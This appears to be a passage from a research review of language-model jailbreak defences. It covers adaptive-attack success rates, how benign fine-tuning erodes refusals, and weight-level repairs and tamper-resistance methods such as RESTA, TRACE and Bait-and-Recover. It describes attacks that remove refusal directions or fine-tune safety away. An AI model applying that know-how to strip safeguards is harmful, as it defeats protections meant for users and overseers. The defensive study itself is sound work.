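One jailbreak doesn't refute a claim that a defence makes attacks ten times as expensive, but a cheaper method of attack would.

Bayoumi and colleagues provide most of what such a test needs. Their attacker sees only the model's replies and has ten attempts per request. They compared a safety reminder, spotlighting (marking the user's text as data), and a layered defence that uses both and has the model check its own answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 HarmBench requests.

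| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: fixed prompts | Qwen2.5 7B: ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence does not keep the ASR below 10 per cent against this attacker on either model. It increases the computing time needed for a successful attack, but not by much. An attack on one request took about four minutes on average on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, each success against the layered defence took about nine minutes of computing on Qwen and 35 on Llama. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because failed attacks use all ten attempts. Most of the attacker's advantage on Qwen came from trying again rather than from reading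 the replies. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could see the replies and on 41 when it could not.

What counts as a successful attack also depends on access. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that automated searches tend either to fail or to produce prompts containing rare marker words, which the operator can recognise. Attacks got harmful answers on 8.27 per cent of requests, but only 1.00 per cent both succeeded and escaped recognition. The lower figure is relevant to a company that checks incoming prompts. Nobody checks them when someone runs a downloaded copy, so the relevant figure there is 8.27 per cent. In one test, the ASR stayed at zero when Du and colleagues raised the search budget from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, which is better evidence than a single short run.

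Retesting can change which defence looks best. On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting performed almost equally against fixed prompts, but spotlighting failed nearly twice as often as the reminder against the attacker with ten attempts. In Wang and colleagues' static test on Vicuna, EVA, circuit breakers and LED were within about two points of each other. Their test with regenerated attacks covered only EVA, so these results don't show which of the three would best resist fresh attacks.

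## Do safety edits last when the weights are changed again?

An edit that blocks jailbreaks can disappear the next time someone trains the model. Companies fine-tune open models on their own data, usually for harmless reasons, and some people alter a model to stop it refusing. A developer who releases an edited model therefore needs to know whether it resists jailbreak prompts, whether its refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning, and whether they survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Attacks such as GCG and PAIR test only the model's resistance to prompts.

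### How harmless training weakens refusal

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight aligned models on five harmless datasets, then gave them harmful requests without jailbreaks. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

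The effect depended on the kind of training data. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 0.7 per cent of the requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions with helpful answers, it answered between 34 and 59 per cent. It still refused almost as often after training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, but the mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers from another model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed the rate, typically by about 5 points and once by 26. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe because one model still refused harmful requests after training on it.

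To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart each classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score for each group and $s$ is the spread of scores within the groups. At the last token of the request, $d'$ was almost unchanged or slightly higher in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original $d'$, compared with 87 per cent in the other models.

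The fine-tuned models therefore still represented the requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. This fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that safety training mostly links information the model already has about harm to a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

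### Can a weight edit survive more training?

The closest evidence on whether weight edits last comes from edits to facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning often weakened these edits, especially in smaller models and when it changed all the weights. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers could also remove an edit, so freezing the edited layers may not protect it.

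*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning made GPT-2 XL lose edited facts more easily than facts learned in its original training. The model also kept fewer edits made with MEMIT than with ROME. DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula, so its edits may be vulnerable too, though refusals could behave differently from facts. DELMAN's edits survived further DELMAN edits, but that is a milder test because fine-tuning shifts a model's activations much more than an edit does.

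A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can also limit which weights may change. Lee and colleagues' layer freeze on Llama 3.1 8B failed against 100 harmful examples, but it worked much better when only five of the 100 training examples were harmful. The model then refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests, compared with at most 10 per cent without the freeze. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent even with the freeze. Freezing could therefore help when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not when someone adds them on purpose.

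### Adding safety back with RESTA

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}})$$

The vector is the aligned model's weights minus those of a copy deliberately trained to be unsafe. RESTA is based on the assumption that fine-tuning makes the desired change but also subtracts some multiple $\lambda$ of this vector. RESTA adds back $\gamma$ times the vector, which would be an exact repair if $\gamma$ equalled $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ is unknown and can differ between models. Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout.

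RESTA was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on code, mathematics and instructions in three languages. Across three sets of harmful questions, it reduced the average share of harmful answers from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent when fine-tuning had trained only a small number of added weights, and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent when it had trained all the weights.

### Safety Direction Adapter

RESTA's vector has a value for every weight it changes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use a much smaller patch, which they intend for organisations that download fine-tuned models without knowing how somebody else trained them. They compute a safety direction from the aligned base model, as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream in the chosen layers, the patch is

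$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

where $v$ is the safety direction for that layer, scaled to length 1. In their main tests on small models, $\lambda$ was 0.2. If the base model's matrix would write 2.0 units along $v$ for some input, the patch adds another 0.4. The update has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of $v$, so two vectors are enough to store it. An operator can attach the same patch to any model fine-tuned from that base and detach it later. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

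Han and Takahashi scored models from 0 to 100 on four measures: safety, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general ability. Higher scores are better on all four. The table shows scores for the aligned base model and average scores for its derivatives before and after the patch.

| Axis | Llama 3.2 1B: base | Fine-tuned | Patched | Qwen3 1.7B: base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
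|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Cyber safety | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless prompts | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

In the Llama group, safety had fallen by about 4.9 points on average, and the patch raised it by about 8.5, putting it above the aligned base. However, one of the eight models counted as fine-tuned was the version from before instruction training, which had never had the base model's alignment. Without it, the average fall was about 3.1 points. The patch lowered the overall average for three of the eight models.

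The Qwen group had lost little safety, but its models refused many more harmless prompts than their base did. The patch slightly worsened this over-refusal. A stronger version, which applied one direction throughout the model, raised the group's cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered its score for answering harmless prompts by 21.8. Results also depended on which harmless prompts were used to compute the direction. In two models that had done badly, using ordinary instructions instead reversed the increase in over-refusal, though in one of them it also reduced the safety gain from 4.6 to 1.6 points.

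All these scores depend heavily on the judges. Three language models labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of the answers. Using just one of the three could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The general ability scores for the small Llama models were also too low to reveal much further damage.

Han and Takahashi ran RESTA on the same Llama models. It raised safety by 5.9 points, less than their patch did, but made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless prompts. Both methods raised the overall average by 2.3 points. The tests used fixed prompts, some of them jailbreaks, and they claim no robustness to adaptive attacks or to attackers who have the weights.

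### Learning the repair in advance with TRACE

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, address a harder case, in which customers of a fine-tuning service may upload harmful data on purpose. The company prepares one patch for each base model by simulating this damage. It alternates between training a copy of the model on a mix of harmful and harmless examples and training the patch to restore refusals in the damaged copy:

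$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1})$$

$\theta_t$ is the damaged model at step $t$, $\phi$ is the patch and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss $L$ is lower when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones correctly. The patch therefore has to work on models with different amounts of damage, whereas RESTA derives its vector from a single unsafe copy.

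Li and colleagues compared the methods on requests from StrongREJECT. The table gives the percentage of safe answers after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B: no repair | RESTA | TRACE | Qwen3.5 9B: no repair | RESTA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 | 99 | 100 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 | 15 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
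| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 8 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Summaries and harmful examples | 11 | 13 | 100 | 2 | 30 | 98 |
| Database queries and harmful examples | 20 | 21 | 98 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| Mathematics and harmful examples | 12 | 21 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

RESTA did much worse here than in its designers' tests, probably because these models had lost far more safety. Increasing its strength improved safety but made models much less useful. In one comparison, safe answers from a model trained on harmful data rose from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but the summary score of a harmless customer's model fell from 50.4 to 6.3. Using TRACE's patch in RESTA's formula gave 97.8 per cent safe answers and a summary score of 46.3, so most of TRACE's advantage seems to come from the patch.

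TRACE changed accuracy on the customers' own tasks by at most 1.7 points. Once the patch existed, applying it took about half a second per customer, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for RESTA and similar methods. Fine-tuning usually takes much longer than either, so this speed is less useful to the company than not having to choose a repair strength for each model.

The task tests covered summaries, database queries and mathematics, so they would not show whether a model tends to refuse harmless requests that sound risky. Li and colleagues also assume that customers can't see the patch or the weights, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

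### A repair that weakens with longer training

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported a repair that needs no safety vector. It splits the weight change made by fine-tuning into simple parts, ordered by size, and removes the two largest from each matrix. The repair restored refusal rates to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models after short training that changed only their attention weights.

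The repair worked less well when training changed the MLPs too and went on for longer. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 100 harmful examples, the repair brought its refusal rate back to 0.85 after one pass of training, but only to 0.34 after eight. The two largest parts made up a slightly greater share of the change after eight passes, but the whole change was more than three times as large, so more of it remained after the repair.

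This decline came from ordinary differences in training. When Lee and colleagues designed an attack specifically to defeat the repair, the repaired model refused nothing. A detector meant to warn of failures caught only 3 of 14, so a developer would have to test the repaired model's refusals directly.

### Making refusal harder to remove

Anyone with a copy of openly released weights can change them again after a safety edit, and anyone who has the original version can use that instead. Defences can make an edit harder to remove, but Han and Takahashi acknowledge that nothing in an open model can make tampering with its refusal direction impossible. They recommend controlled release of their patches because people could adapt them to weaken refusal.

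*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) defends against automated tools that estimate the refusal direction and search for weight changes that suppress it. The defence adds small trained components to pairs of neighbouring layers. In each pair, one layer distorts the signal that the tool measures, and the next corrects the distortion before it affects the answer.

The study ran 200-trial searches against four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and recorded the lowest refusal rate each search reached. It counted only changes that kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.10. Under this limit, the defence raised the mean minimum refusal rate from 16.25 to 71.75 per cent. With a limit of 1.0, which allows much larger behavioural changes, the rate rose from 3.75 to 54 per cent. General knowledge scores barely changed, though the smallest model's instruction-following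 score fell by 3.9 points.

These results cover only one tool, using its usual method for estimating the refusal direction. *Bait-and-Recover* did not test other estimators and does not claim to protect against further fine-tuning.

Labunets explored a simpler change, training the model to start its refusals in different ways. When every refusal begins with the same word, training pushes the activations in similar directions, which can concentrate refusal in a single direction that is easy to remove. The variety of opening words has a simple measure, called stable rank:

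$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

$f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. The measure is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 first words.

Labunets trained copies of a model with one billion parameters to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words for the refusals. He compared the copies once each refused about 60 per cent of the questions. With more varied openings, refusal depended on more directions, and removing the main one eliminated fewer refusals. Labunets did not test removing several directions, and he considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

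Varied refusals may also weaken resistance to jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues found that EVA blocked far more GCG attacks with one stock refusal than with a separate refusal for each request. These experiments used different methods and models, so they don't prove that a designer must choose between varied refusals and resistance to prompts. But a designer who picks a stock refusal because it blocks more jailbreaks should also test how easily someone could remove it.
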